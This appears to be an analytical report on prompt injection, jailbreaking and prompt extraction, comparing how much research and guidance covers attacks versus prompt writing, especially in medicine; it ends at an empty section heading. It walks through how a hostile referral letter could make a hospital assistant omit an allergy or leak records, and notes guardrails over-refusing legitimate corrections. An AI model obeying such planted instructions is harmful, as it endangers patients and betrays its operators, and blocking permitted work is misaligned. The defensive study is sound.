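# Adversarial Prompting and Prompt-Writing Guidance: The Research Gap and the State of Defences

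## What adversarial prompting is and what the claim of neglect says

Adversarial prompting is the practice of writing text that makes a language model act against the intentions of the people who built it, deployed it or use it. Prompt-writing guidance, also called prompt engineering, consists of tutorials, advice and research on how to word a request so that a model does a task well. Reviewers have claimed that adversarial prompting gets far less attention than prompt-writing guidance, and that few remedies for it exist.

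A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce new text by predicting one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The prompt is the text that goes into the model, and in a commercial product it comes from several sources. The company writes a system prompt, which gives standing instructions on the task, the tone and the limits. Companies usually hide this text from users and regard it as intellectual property (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models*). The user adds a message, and the software may add documents, search results or emails. A model becomes an agent when the software also gives it tools. The model writes a request to search a mailbox or edit a record, and the software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt.

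### One stream of instructions and data

A hospital might use an assistant to summarise referral letters. In the system prompt, the supplier tells the model to summarise each letter, list current medicines and mark urgent cases. When a clinician asks for a summary of the morning's letters, the software fetches them. The letters come from family doctors, private clinics and sometimes patients, none of whom the hospital controls. In *SoK*, a systematisation of knowledge on prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write such an input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the data, here the letters. The model should follow the instructions in s and u, and treat everything in d only as material to work on.

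The software, however, joins s, u and d into a single sequence of tokens before the model processes them. The markers between the parts are also tokens, and the model learns what they mean only through training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a 2026 survey of security threats, describes the model as resolving conflicting instructions "through learned heuristics rather than hard constraints". Developers train models to rank instructions by their source. In the vendors' documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, the trainer's safety rules come first, then the platform's and the developer's prompts, then the user's message, while retrieved documents, web pages and tool results have no authority. The hospital's letters therefore rank at the bottom. But because the ranking is only a learned tendency, a passage in a letter can still override an instruction that should outrank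 it.

A model can follow instructions in retrieved text even when no attacker put them there. *Prompt injection* (2025), a series of posts by software developer Simon Willison, includes a case from June 2024. Someone built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation for Willison's software, asked it about the meaning of life and got a reply in the voice of a gerbil. The documentation contained a sample prompt that asked a model to play a gerbil. The search component retrieved that prompt, and the model followed it.

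### Jailbreaks, injections and prompt extraction

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce or do something its safety rules forbid. A staff member who coaxes the hospital's assistant into explaining how to make a poison has jailbroken it without using the letters.

Prompt injection is input that a model obeys as an instruction although it has no authority to instruct. In direct injection the user types it, for instance to make the assistant abandon its summaries and do some other job that the supplier has ruled out. In indirect injection it sits in a document, a web page or a tool result. Li and Fung, in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, trace the indirect kind through an email assistant, and the same steps apply in the hospital:

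1. Somebody sends the clinic a letter containing a passage meant for the model and not for a doctor.
2. A clinician later asks for the morning's summaries, and the software adds the letter to the prompt along with all the others.
3. The model follows the passage instead of, or as well as, the request. It might leave out an allergy or mark a routine case as urgent.

The clinician has done nothing unusual and may not notice anything wrong. The harm depends on what the assistant can access. If it can only write summaries, the harm is limited to a wrong summary, which is still serious in a hospital. If it can open other patients' records and send messages, whoever wrote the letter may be able to obtain those records. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises designers to assume the worst case and judge the impact by what an attacker could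 do with direct access to the same tools.

Prompt extraction, also called prompt leaking, leakage or stealing, is an attempt to obtain the system prompt itself. For example, a rival supplier might want the hospital's system prompt. Xia and colleagues distinguish two kinds of success: recovering the prompt word for word, and building a substitute that produces the same outputs. Researchers who use different tests of success will report different extraction rates for the same system, so figures from two papers may not be comparable.

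### How prompt injection got its name

Several people found the problem within a few months in 2022. Preamble, an AI security company, says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it reported the problem privately to OpenAI on 3 May and made the report public on 22 September. On 13 May a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, were vulnerable to a "prompt-injection attack". Willison later credited that post as the origin of the term.

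On 11 September, the data scientist Riley Goodside publicly posted examples in which GPT-3 followed commands in the text it was given to translate instead of translating it. The model still followed the submitted text when he added a warning to his instructions. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, apparently unaware of the May post. Within days, Twitter users had hijacked a recruitment company's GPT-3 bot and made it reveal its own instructions. The AI Incident Database keeps the press reports of this episode.

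Willison took the name from SQL injection, a classic attack on databases that are queried in the language SQL. A careless program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can run commands. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Willison hoped language models could likewise have one channel for instructions and another for data. A reader told him that one GPT-3 model already accepted the two separately and was still vulnerable. By April 2023 he had concluded that this fix was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

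The NCSC now objects to the comparison. In a post of 8 December 2025, reported in Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the agency warned that people who think of the two attacks as alike put their systems at risk. It describes a language-model system as "inherently confusable".

### Where a jailbreak ends and an injection begins

Writers distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking in different ways. Willison counts an attack as injection only if it involves joining trusted and untrusted text. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works, so a single attack can be both. Li and Fung treat injection as a technique and jailbreaking as an objective, and they criticise earlier surveys for listing the two as parallel kinds of attack. They class nearly every attack made through the input of a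 finished model as injection.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) instead separates prompt injection from jailbreaking by what the adversary wants. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes them as successive steps of one attack, in which injection gets the hostile text into the prompt and a jailbreak then removes the limit that would have blocked the unwanted action. According to *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a blog post by the vendor Pillar Security, two reference lists that security teams consult, from OWASP and MITRE, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

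The choice changes what a literature count includes. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. They left out dedicated jailbreak benchmarks because a list of harmful requests with no system prompt contains no instructions for an injection to override. Compilers who followed Li and Fung could have included many of those benchmarks. The corpus is incomplete in any case, because it includes only datasets under one open licence. Search terms also affect the count. A search for "jailbreak" alone can miss a paper on hostile referral letters, and a search for "prompt injection" alone can miss most work on safety rules. A low count may therefore reflect the choice of words as much as a lack of research.

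### Scoring attacks and defences

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal under a stated test. If a tester plants hostile passages in 200 letters and the assistant follows 30 of them, the rate is 15%. The attacker's own problem is a different one. In the notation of Damianakis and Psounis, the attacker looks for the text x that achieves

sup Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], over all x in Vᵏ

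V is the model's vocabulary of tokens, k is the length of the text, R is the model's response and O is the attacker's objective. JUDGE is a fixed test of whether the response meets the objective. The formula uses a probability because a model's output varies from run to run. "Sup" stands for supremum, roughly the best value that any text can reach. A success rate over a list of attacks is an average, so it cannot exceed the success rate of the best attack. Sampling error aside, the tester's 15% is therefore a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. The best text may do much better than 15%, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ different texts of 50 tokens.

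Defences can therefore be tested in two ways. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written without knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted against the particular defence under test. In the hospital example, a static test would run a stock of known hostile letters through the assistant, while an adaptive attacker would study which letters the defence stops and rewrite those.

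A low success rate per attempt can also mislead. Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public attack competitions achieved their objective. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, an attacker with 100 tries would still succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a success rate means little without the number of tries.

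Defences can also refuse or block harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. Many systems rely on guardrails, separate checks on a model's input or output that block or change what they classify as unsafe. Suppose a family doctor writes to the hospital asking it to disregard an earlier letter because the dose was wrong. A crude filter would classify this as an injection, and if the filter blocked it, the clinic would lose a correction to a prescription. A filter that blocked every letter would reduce the attack success rate to 0%, but it would be useless because no legitimate letter would get through. *Adversarial Prompting in LLMs*, a chapter in the online Prompt Engineering Guide, mentions the same trade-off in ChatGPT, whose guardrails may prevent behaviour that users want.

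### Three claims in one

Templin, Perez and colleagues (2024), for instance, make the complaint of neglect in a medical review, *Addressing 6 challenges in generative AI for digital health*. The complaint about defences is older. Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it. Such complaints combine three claims: that researchers study adversarial prompting little compared with prompt-writing guidance, that they have proposed few defences, and that the defences do not work well enough. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others, for example by believing that dozens of defences exist but none works well enough.

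The claim that research on adversarial prompting is scarce compares it with research on prompt writing, so testing the claim requires counts of papers on both subjects, taken from the same database and years with search terms of similar breadth. Damianakis and Psounis found more than twenty public datasets on prompt injection and more than a dozen taxonomies of injection and jailbreak attacks, which makes it hard to call the subject neglected within computer security, but they did not count papers on prompt writing. The answer may also differ between fields, such as computer security and medicine. Prompting guides are evidence of what practitioners learn, and they could omit attacks that researchers study heavily.

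The claim that there are few defences is doubtful if taken literally, since Damianakis and Psounis list several families of them, including special training, detectors and designs that restrict what an agent may do. It is more plausible that researchers produce many more attacks than defences. The attack-to-defence ratio tests this by dividing the number of attack papers or methods in a stated collection by the number of defence papers or methods. The ratio depends on how the compilers classify papers that do both, and on whether they count a variant of a known method as a new one.

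Controlled experiments, formal results on what any defence could achieve, and records of deployed systems are the relevant evidence for the claim that defences do not work well enough. Static tests carry little weight, for the reasons above. The claim also needs a standard for "enough". Willison holds that 99% is a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining gap. That standard is sensible for an agent that can change prescriptions, but probably too strict for a summariser that has no tools and whose readers also check the letters. A defence that keeps attack success low when independent testers adapt to it, without blocking much of the clinic's ordinary post, would be strong evidence against the claim.

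## A medical literature review that counted both subjects

In a scoping review published in PLOS Digital Health in May 2024, Templin and colleagues counted advice on prompt writing and mentions of jailbreaking in the same set of medical papers. A scoping review is a systematic search that maps what a body of literature covers without pooling its results.

In early March 2024, the review searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, for papers whose title or abstract contained a term from each of three groups. The first group named kinds of model, such as "GPT", "ChatGPT" and "Large Language Model". The second listed ten concerns: "Bias", "Patient Privacy", "HIPAA" (the US health privacy law), "Hallucination", "Prompting", "Jailbreaking", "Governance", "Oversight", "FDA" and "GDPR". The third contained only the word "Medicine".

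The search returned 173 papers. The team removed 53 that had no abstract or were off topic, including papers on medical education and scientific writing, and kept 120. Of these, 62 reported primary research, 34 were reviews, 28 were opinion pieces and 15 presented a new model; 20 papers fit more than one category. The oldest dated from April 2021, but most came out after September 2023, so the review mainly describes about six months of writing. Two reviewers read each paper independently and used a standard form to record the challenges it discussed and the practices it recommended.

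| Content of the paper | Papers | Share of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (false output) | 77 | 64% |
| Bias | 69 | 58% |
| Privacy | 39 | 33% |
| Importance of heuristics for effective prompts | 39 | 33% |
| Regulation | 37 | 31% |
| Misprompting | 9 | 7.5% |
| Overreliance on text models | 8 | 6.7% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 2.5% |

Papers that stressed prompting heuristics, or rules of thumb, outnumbered papers that mentioned jailbreaking by 13 to 1. But papers on most other subjects outnumbered jailbreaking papers by at least as much. The ratio was 13 to 1 for privacy and about 26 to 1 for hallucination.

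Templin and colleagues also thought medicine lacked enough guidance on prompt writing. They saw gaps in both basic and advanced knowledge, and noted that most available resources were commercial guides to particular products. They complained that medical authors often discussed bias, privacy, hallucination and regulation but seldom evaluated jailbreaking. The contrast between jailbreaking and prompt writing follows from their numbers, but it was not their main point.

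### Remedies in the 2024 review

Templin and colleagues wrote little about remedies and were not hopeful. They wrote that both open-source and closed-source models are vulnerable to character sequences that induce harmful or biased content, and warned that some attacks can recover personal information from a model's training data. They were uncertain whether model providers could mitigate this. They argued that retraining a model to patch a weakness is often unfeasible because the models are so large.

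The reviewers still recommended that medical users deploy algorithms to reduce attacks, and they cited SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks. They also suggested that open-source models carry less risk of attack because users can verify them from end to end. This is doubtful because, although inspection may help a hospital detect tampering with a model, an untampered model can still follow malicious instructions in a referral letter.

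The team counted several kinds of recommendation, including outside expert review of model output (49 papers), more transparency (42), and adjusting model settings to reduce hallucination (11). They published no such count for defences against attacks, so the part of the complaint about a lack of solutions rests on their judgement rather than their data.

### What the ratio of 13 to 1 measures

The 39 papers recommended that practitioners understand how to word prompts, but they may not have studied prompting themselves. A study of prompting compares two or more wordings and measures the difference. A paper that checked ChatGPT's answers to cancer patients and ended by advising doctors to learn prompting would have counted, even if it used one prompt throughout. The three jailbreaking papers mentioned jailbreaking as a concern, which a paper can do without testing an attack. The ratio therefore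 compares advice with warnings, and the ratio of prompting studies to attack studies could be higher or lower.

The nine papers on misprompting make the ratio somewhat uncertain. A figure caption labels this category "misprompting/jailbreaking", so the nine probably include the three jailbreaking papers. The others may deal with honest users whose requests the model misunderstood. If all nine were about attacks, the ratio would fall to a little over 4 to 1. In any case, the count of jailbreaking papers is so small that three more would have halved the ratio.

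When the two reviewers disagreed about a paper, the team took the union of their answers, so one reviewer's tick was enough. This rule can only raise the counts. Suppose each reviewer wrongly ticks a given box for 5% of papers, independently of the other. Then 1 − 0.95² of the papers, or nearly 10%, get a wrong tick, which is about 12 papers in 120. Such errors are more likely when the category is vague, such as whether a paper stresses the importance of prompting heuristics, than when it is clear, such as whether a paper mentions jailbreaking. The rule has therefore probably inflated the count of 39 for heuristics more than the count of 3 for jailbreaking. The low count for jailbreaking is also more credible because even this generous rule produced only three papers.

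The search terms, however, probably caused the review to undercount attack papers. They included "Jailbreaking" but not "prompt injection", "adversarial", "attack" or "security". Attack studies published since the 2024 search use the missing terms in their titles, including Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, and *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. Repeating that search would find them only if their abstracts matched its terms.

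Two other choices matter less. Requiring the word "medicine" would miss the many medical abstracts that use only "clinical" or "health care", but there is no obvious reason it would remove more papers on one subject than on the other. The team may also have lost some advice on prompts by leaving out medical education and scientific writing, since students and authors are among those who receive it.

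The reliance on PubMed alone is more serious, because PubMed covers computer science poorly. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) searched much more widely for tests of how medical language models perform on altered, misleading or hostile input. They found 13 studies that used adversarial prompts. At the time of their search, four were in journals, eight were preprints (papers posted before peer review) and one was in the proceedings of an AI conference, so a search of medical journals alone would have missed most of them.

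Yet a wider search might not have changed the 2024 result much. Chang and colleagues looked for studies from January 2023 onwards and found none from 2023. Medical researchers had apparently published very few tests of this kind by March 2024, in journals or anywhere else, so the scarcity Templin and colleagues reported was probably real.

### Later reviews of the medical literature

It is harder to tell whether the gap has since closed, because later reviewers did not count papers on prompt writing, so there is no later figure to compare with the 13 to 1. Chang and colleagues counted robustness tests. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) counted the qualities that researchers measure when they evaluate medical models. *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2025) covers studies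 that used patients' own data. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a Viewpoint, an opinion article that did not survey the literature.

| Publication | Search | Papers kept | Count for attacks or security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templin and colleagues | PubMed, March 2024 | 120 | 3 mention jailbreaking |
| Matsuoka and colleagues | PubMed, Scopus, Web of Science, IEEE Xplore and arXiv, 15 January 2025 | 247 | 0 on security, 2 on privacy, 17 on robustness |
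| *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care* | PubMed and Embase, 20 July 2025 | 464 | No count of attack tests; 178 report no privacy technique |
| Chang and colleagues | PubMed, Embase, Web of Science, IEEE Xplore, ACM Digital Library, arXiv and medRxiv, 23 September 2025 | 33 | 13 use adversarial prompts |
| Goh and colleagues | None | None | None |

Medical researchers now test attacks. Of the 13 studies that Chang and colleagues found, three date from 2024 and ten from the first nine months of 2025. But research on medical language models as a whole also grew quickly. The privacy review includes 188 studies from 2024 and 256 from the first seven months of 2025. Three attack tests in 2024 are too few to establish whether attack testing grew faster than the field.

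Chang and colleagues screened 5,331 records and kept 33 studies, of which these 13 make up 39%. This share is not comparable with the 2.5% for 2024, because the team was looking for robustness tests and its search terms included "adversarial" and "red team", which made a high share likely. The team also defined adversarial prompts broadly, as prompts designed to exploit a model's weaknesses or to induce unstable, unsafe or unintended output. Only two of the 13 titles mention prompt injection and one mentions a jailbreak. Another of the 13 studies tests how models perform on the Chinese dental licensing examination.

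Their criteria were narrow in that they excluded tools that only summarise information, such as programs that write discharge summaries. An assistant that only summarises referral letters would fall outside the review, even if someone had tested it thoroughly against hostile letters.

Chang and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint to Templin and colleagues. They accept that adversarial tests are essential for finding technical failures, but they think researchers concentrate on them at the expense of ordinary clinical use. By their coding, only 11 of the 33 studies used scenarios that a practising clinician could plausibly produce. They coded 19 as implausible, 15 of them because the test relied on an intent to deceive that they did not expect in real clinical interactions.

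This coding makes sense when a clinician writes the prompt, since the clinician has no reason to mislead the tool, but it works badly for indirect injection, where the hostile text comes from someone else. The reviewers list hidden instructions in images among their examples of implausible tests. A reader who used the coding to set priorities would give too little weight to the attack that a hospital can least control.

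From 25,156 records, Matsuoka and colleagues kept 247 studies that evaluated a language model in health care and reported a numerical result. Of these, 143 examined accuracy, only two had a result under privacy, and none had one under "security assurance".

The zero depends heavily on how the team sorted the results. They used keywords to match the terms in each study to categories, so "security" went to the security category, "harm" to control of harmful information, and "robust" or "consistency" to robustness. A result on how often a jailbreak produced harmful advice could therefore be counted among the 23 on harmful information or the 17 on robustness. The team used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to help with the sorting and checked its work with an automated consistency test rather than against human judgement. They acknowledge that errors may remain, particularly in rare categories.

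The list by Chang and colleagues confirms that zero is too low a count of attack research. It contains three studies with adversarial prompts that were already on arXiv in 2024, before Matsuoka and colleagues searched it in January 2025. Either their search and selection missed these studies or their sorting put them in other categories. Their figure is better evidence about labels and priorities, since hardly anyone in the 247 evaluations of medical models treated security as a quality to measure and report. Matsuoka and colleagues interpret the result as a gap in reporting, not as proof that the systems performed badly.

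Matsuoka and colleagues also used a stricter rule than Templin and colleagues. They kept a record only if all three reviewers agreed, while Templin and colleagues counted a topic if at least one reviewer marked it. The stricter rule tends to produce lower counts, so part of any difference between the two reviews comes from the procedure.

The privacy review covers more studies but has less information about attacks. All 464 studies used patient health information, and 178 (38.4%) reported no technique for protecting it. Most of the others removed names and similar identifiers, but only six studies assessed how well this worked. Removing identifiers limits what an attacker can obtain through prompt injection but does not make the injection less likely to succeed.

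*Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care* mentions prompt injection as a risk, but the reviewers did not record whether any study had tested for it. They would have missed many such tests anyway, because they excluded preprints, public datasets and simulated patients. Eight of the 13 attack studies in the robustness review were preprints, and a researcher who wants to attack a medical model has good reason to use simulated patients. The 39 privacy papers of 2024 are not a baseline for these figures, because Templin and colleagues counted papers that raised privacy as a concern, whereas the later reviewers counted studies that used patient data, whether or not they discussed the risk.

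Medical authors now describe remedies in much more detail than they did in 2024. Goh and colleagues discuss direct and indirect injection, jailbreaking and system prompt leakage, and give a checklist of 16 safeguards with the people responsible for each. They propose four layers of protection for a model in use. The hospital authenticates users and limits how many requests they can make. Software screens incoming text, including imported notes and documents, for known attack patterns. A further check blocks any action outside the model's permissions. Finally, a clinician or administrator must approve high-impact actions, such as changing a patient's record.

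Templin and colleagues asked whether providers could repair the model, whereas Goh and colleagues expect that any one layer of defence may fail and try to limit the damage. They recommend adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks, but accept that developers cannot anticipate every attack. They are also more cautious about open-source models, because an attacker can alter a model's parameters and distribute the altered version without visibly changing its benchmark scores.

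The article does not test the scheme and says it needs validation in real health-care settings. One weakness is that the approval step covers actions, such as updating a medication list, but not summaries. The only check on a summary after the model writes it is a filter for harmful or sensitive content. If the input screen misses a hostile letter and the assistant leaves an allergy out of the summary as a result, the filter will not detect the omission.

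## What the prompt-writing literature says about attacks

A doctor or developer who wants to learn prompt writing will probably start with a survey, a tutorial or an online guide. The medical count of 39 papers to 3 is weak evidence of what these texts teach, because it covers papers on medical language models in general. Surveys of prompting also give the number of studies on prompting itself, which the medical count lacked.

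### The Prompt Report

In *The Prompt Report*, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) tried to catalogue the general-purpose techniques for wording prompts. They searched arXiv, Semantic Scholar and ACL (an archive of computational linguistics) with 44 keywords, mainly in February 2024, and found 4,247 distinct records. People labelled 1,661 papers by hand. Two annotators who independently read the same 300 papers agreed on 92% of them. The team then prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to sort the remaining papers. In a check against 100 human-labelled papers, 89% of the papers GPT-4 accepted were relevant, but it missed a quarter of the relevant ones. The final collection contains 1,565 papers. From it, the team identified 58 techniques for text prompts, such as giving the model worked examples, asking it to reason step by step, or splitting a task into parts.

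The count of 1,565 papers is too broad to measure research on prompt writing. Keywords such as "few-shot learning" and "in-context learning" bring in papers on how models learn from examples, and the instructions to GPT-4 allowed papers that merely contained prompting. The collection also includes attack papers. Two of the 44 keywords are "jailbreak prompt" and "prompt injection", and the team confirms in its notes on the dataset that it contains papers on injection. Comparing the 1,565 with a separate count of attack papers would therefore include some papers in both counts.

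Schulhoff and colleagues devote about two of the 45 pages before their reference list to security, and about seven to how an engineer developed a single prompt for detecting a sign of suicidal crisis in people's posts. In the security section, they define injection and jailbreaking and describe the main risks: leaks of training data and system prompts, insecure code, and embarrassing or costly replies from customer-service chatbots. They then discuss detectors, guardrails and warnings in the prompt as defences.

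They call injection and jailbreaking unsolved problems that "likely are impossible to solve entirely". They think detectors generally help more than warnings in the prompt, and they cite an earlier study with hundreds of thousands of malicious prompts, in which no warning-based defence was fully secure. Their own two case studies, a comparison of six prompting techniques on 2,800 multiple-choice exam questions and the suicide-risk prompt, do not test attacks.

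One footnote shows how knowledge of ordinary prompt writing can help a defender. Language models tend to agree with what a prompt assumes. If a developer asks a model to find every instance in which the user's input is harmful, the wording assumes that the input is harmful, and the model may agree. A detector with such a prompt could over-refuse, blocking harmless requests because the prompt is poorly worded.

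### Prompting advice for medicine

*Prompt Engineering Paradigms for Medical Applications* (Zaghir, Naguib and colleagues, 2024) is a scoping review of 114 studies from 2022 to 2024. In 78 of them, researchers wrote the prompts by hand. The others adapted models in more technical ways, such as training part of the prompt as a string of numbers. The review does not discuss attacks. Its closest advice is about privacy. Because seven of the studies had used ChatGPT on sensitive clinical data, it recommends that researchers with sensitive data prefer a model that runs locally. Running a model locally keeps patient records inside the hospital but does not protect against prompt injection.

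The 114 studies allow a better comparison than the 39 papers that recommended prompting skills. In their later review of robustness tests, Chang and colleagues found three medical studies from 2024 that used adversarial prompts, and none from 2023. The 114 studies outnumber these three by 38 to 1, or by 26 to 1 counting only those with hand-written prompts. Both ratios are approximate, because the two teams used different search terms and Chang and colleagues left out tools that only summarise.

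Many of the 114 studies also did not compare wordings. Zaghir and colleagues looked closely at 45 papers on prompts with few or no examples, and 22 of these reported results for a single prompt without explaining how the researchers chose it. But even if only a quarter of the 78 studies compared wordings, that would be about 20 studies, more than six for every attack study. This supports the claim that researchers in medicine studied prompt writing much more than attacks up to the end of 2024.

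Tutorials for clinicians are no better on attacks. *Prompt Engineering as an Important Emerging Skill for Medical Professionals* (Meskó, 2023) gives 13 recommendations, such as being specific, describing the setting and asking the model to play a role. Meskó warns about outdated training data, wrong answers and breaches of confidentiality, but does not mention attacks. This omission is reasonable for a doctor who types a question into ChatGPT, since nobody else has written any part of the prompt. It is harder to defend for other uses Meskó lists, such as record keeping and communication with patients, where the prompt may contain text from strangers.

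*In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* (Berghea, Berghea and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature up to August 2025. It does not mention attacks either, although attacks on medical models were already appearing in journals by then. The guardrails it recommends are meant to stop a model from giving unsafe advice, such as a precise drug dose. It also recommends retrieval, in which the software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, to reduce false answers. The risk of injection is probably small with a curated medical database. But a developer who applied the same advice to a hospital's incoming letters would be adding text that outsiders control, and the review contains no warning about this.

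### General guides and the Chen survey

Hewing and Leinhos (2024), in *The Prompt Canvas*, condensed the research into a one-page chart for pupils, students and employees. They searched titles in October 2024, got 718 hits and selected five articles as their main sources. The chart has four main categories: role and audience, task and steps, context and references, and format and tone. Neither the categories nor the eight recommended techniques include anything on attacks. The chart's advice includes adding documents and earlier reports as context, which is how indirect injection reaches a model.

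Hewing and Leinhos considered *The Prompt Report* the most comprehensive of their five sources, but their chart leaves out its security warnings. Their selection rule may partly explain the omission, because it gave priority to techniques that appeared in several sources. A topic that a single survey covers in two pages would be unlikely to be included, however important it was.

The open Prompt Engineering Guide covers attacks as part of prompt writing, with a full chapter on injection, prompt leaking and jailbreaking. The chapter offers five tactics for defence and encourages readers to test their own prompts for weaknesses. It reports that another user defeated one formatting trick and that the writer could not get a second to work at all. The most hopeful suggestion is to train a model on examples of the task so that it depends less on instructions. But many of the tests used text-davinci-003,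 a GPT-3 model from 2022, and the most recent item in the reading list dates from January 2024. A developer who builds agents today could learn the basic idea from this chapter, but not how current models behave.

The survey by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models*, gives security more space, with a long section on attacks on training and attacks through the prompt. A table lists seven strategies for defending against prompt attacks: screening prompts, rule-based filters, anomaly detection, moderation of outputs, training on attack examples, access control, and shared testing by the security community. It gives each strategy's purpose, main techniques and some uses, but no success rates, so readers cannot tell from it which strategies work.

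Chen and colleagues' survey gives little support to the complaint that researchers neglect attacks. They write that prompt hacking "has received increasing attention in academic circles", and their call for continuous research on security does not imply that little has been done.

A more serious problem is that Chen and colleagues tell beginners that putting delimiters, such as triple quotation marks, around a user's text will "ensure that the user input is treated strictly as data". Their evidence is a single example in which GPT-4 summarised a hostile passage instead of obeying it. A delimiter that failed nine times in ten would still pass a single test one time in ten. The claim also conflicts with the finding, cited by Schulhoff and colleagues, that no defence made only of prompt wording was fully secure. Chen and colleagues recommend several further layers of defence in their section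 on security, but a beginner who read only the section on basic techniques would have false confidence in delimiters. Hewing and Leinhos recommend delimiters only to make prompts clearer, which is a much safer claim.

### A tally of seven works

The table below is a tally compiled for this report. It covers seven works whose main subject is prompt writing, chosen by hand to include broad surveys, medical publications and guides for general readers. It excludes the guides that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish for their own models, so it does not show what developers learn from those companies.

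| Work | Intended readers | Content on attacks | Advice on defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulhoff and colleagues | Researchers and developers | About 2 of 45 pages | Detectors help more than warnings in the prompt; neither is complete |
| Chen and colleagues | Researchers and developers | Long section | Seven strategies, and delimiters |
| Prompt Engineering Guide | Developers | Full chapter | Five tactics, with no guarantee |
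| Zaghir and colleagues | Medical researchers | None | None; local models for privacy |
| Meskó | Health professionals | None | None |
| Berghea and colleagues | Clinicians and researchers | None | None; guardrails against unsafe medical advice |
| Hewing and Leinhos | Pupils, students and employees | None in the chart's categories or techniques | None; delimiters for clarity |

Three of the seven works cover attacks, and all three are for technical readers. None of the three medical works covers them. This suggests that the complaint of neglect is more justified for guides for doctors and office workers than for surveys for researchers. However, the seven works were chosen by hand, so they cannot establish what share of all guides omit attacks.

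The three works that cover attacks concentrate on the direct kind. Schulhoff and colleagues define prompt injection as overriding the developer's instructions with user input, and Chen and colleagues also place the malicious instructions in the user's prompt. The examples in the Prompt Engineering Guide are all prompts that somebody could type, and none involves an agent that reads documents and uses tools. Someone who studied all three would be well prepared for a user who misuses a chatbot, but less prepared for an honest clinician who asks the assistant to summarise a referral letter containing malicious instructions.

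### Average results and the worst case

More pages on attacks would not turn a prompting guide into a security manual, because the two kinds of advice have different aims. In an appendix, Schulhoff and colleagues express the aim of prompt writing as a formula. In slightly simpler notation, the best prompt template T* is

T* = argmax E[S(A, y)], over all templates T

Here x is an input from a dataset, A is the model's answer when the template contains x, y is the correct answer, and S is a score for how well A matches y. E is the average score over the dataset, and "argmax" means the template with the highest average. The inputs are fixed in advance, and nobody chooses them to make the template fail.

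A defender has no such luck with the inputs. The defence d has to hold against the attacker's best text x or, in the notation of Damianakis and Psounis:

minimise sup Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], where the supremum is over x and the minimum over d

The defender must achieve this without blocking ordinary requests.

Suppose the hospital tries two system prompts on 1,000 ordinary letters. The assistant summarises 950 of them correctly with the first prompt and 970 with the second, so a prompting guide would rightly favour the second. But suppose the second prompt always fails on letters with an unusual feature that only one of the 1,000 has. This weakness lowers its accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, and the hospital might never notice it. An attacker who discovers the feature can put it in every letter and succeed every time.

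Seemingly trivial changes to a prompt can greatly affect a model's performance, which gives an attacker many variations to try. Schulhoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which small changes moved the score of Meta's LLaMA2-7B from nearly 0 to 0.804 on some tasks. The experiment measured performance on ordinary tasks, not resistance to attack. But an attacker who controls part of the text can try several versions and keep whichever serves the attack, just as a prompt writer can try several formats and keep the best.

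Repeated attempts also help both users and attackers. Chen and colleagues advise users to generate several answers and pick the best. If each answer has an independent 60% chance of being good, the chance of at least one good answer in three is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. An attacker's chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts in the same way.

An average score can hide a danger even in a single answer. Berghea and colleagues propose rating medical answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, coherence and safety, with provisional weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. An answer with full marks on the first three and the lowest mark for safety would score 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 out of 5. That may be tolerable for comparing prompts in a study, but a hospital would want a minimum safety score that high marks elsewhere could not offset.

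A prompt-writing tip such as "be specific" stays useful even when everyone knows it, although a new model may respond to it differently. Publishing a defence, however, lets attackers study it, as happened with the formatting trick in the Prompt Engineering Guide.

Clinicians do not need to learn adversarial testing to write good prompts. A guide for them could still explain in a few sentences that text from other people may contain instructions and that careful wording cannot reliably stop a model from following them. The four works with no content on attacks could have included this warning without becoming much longer.

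## How many papers study attacks and how many study defences

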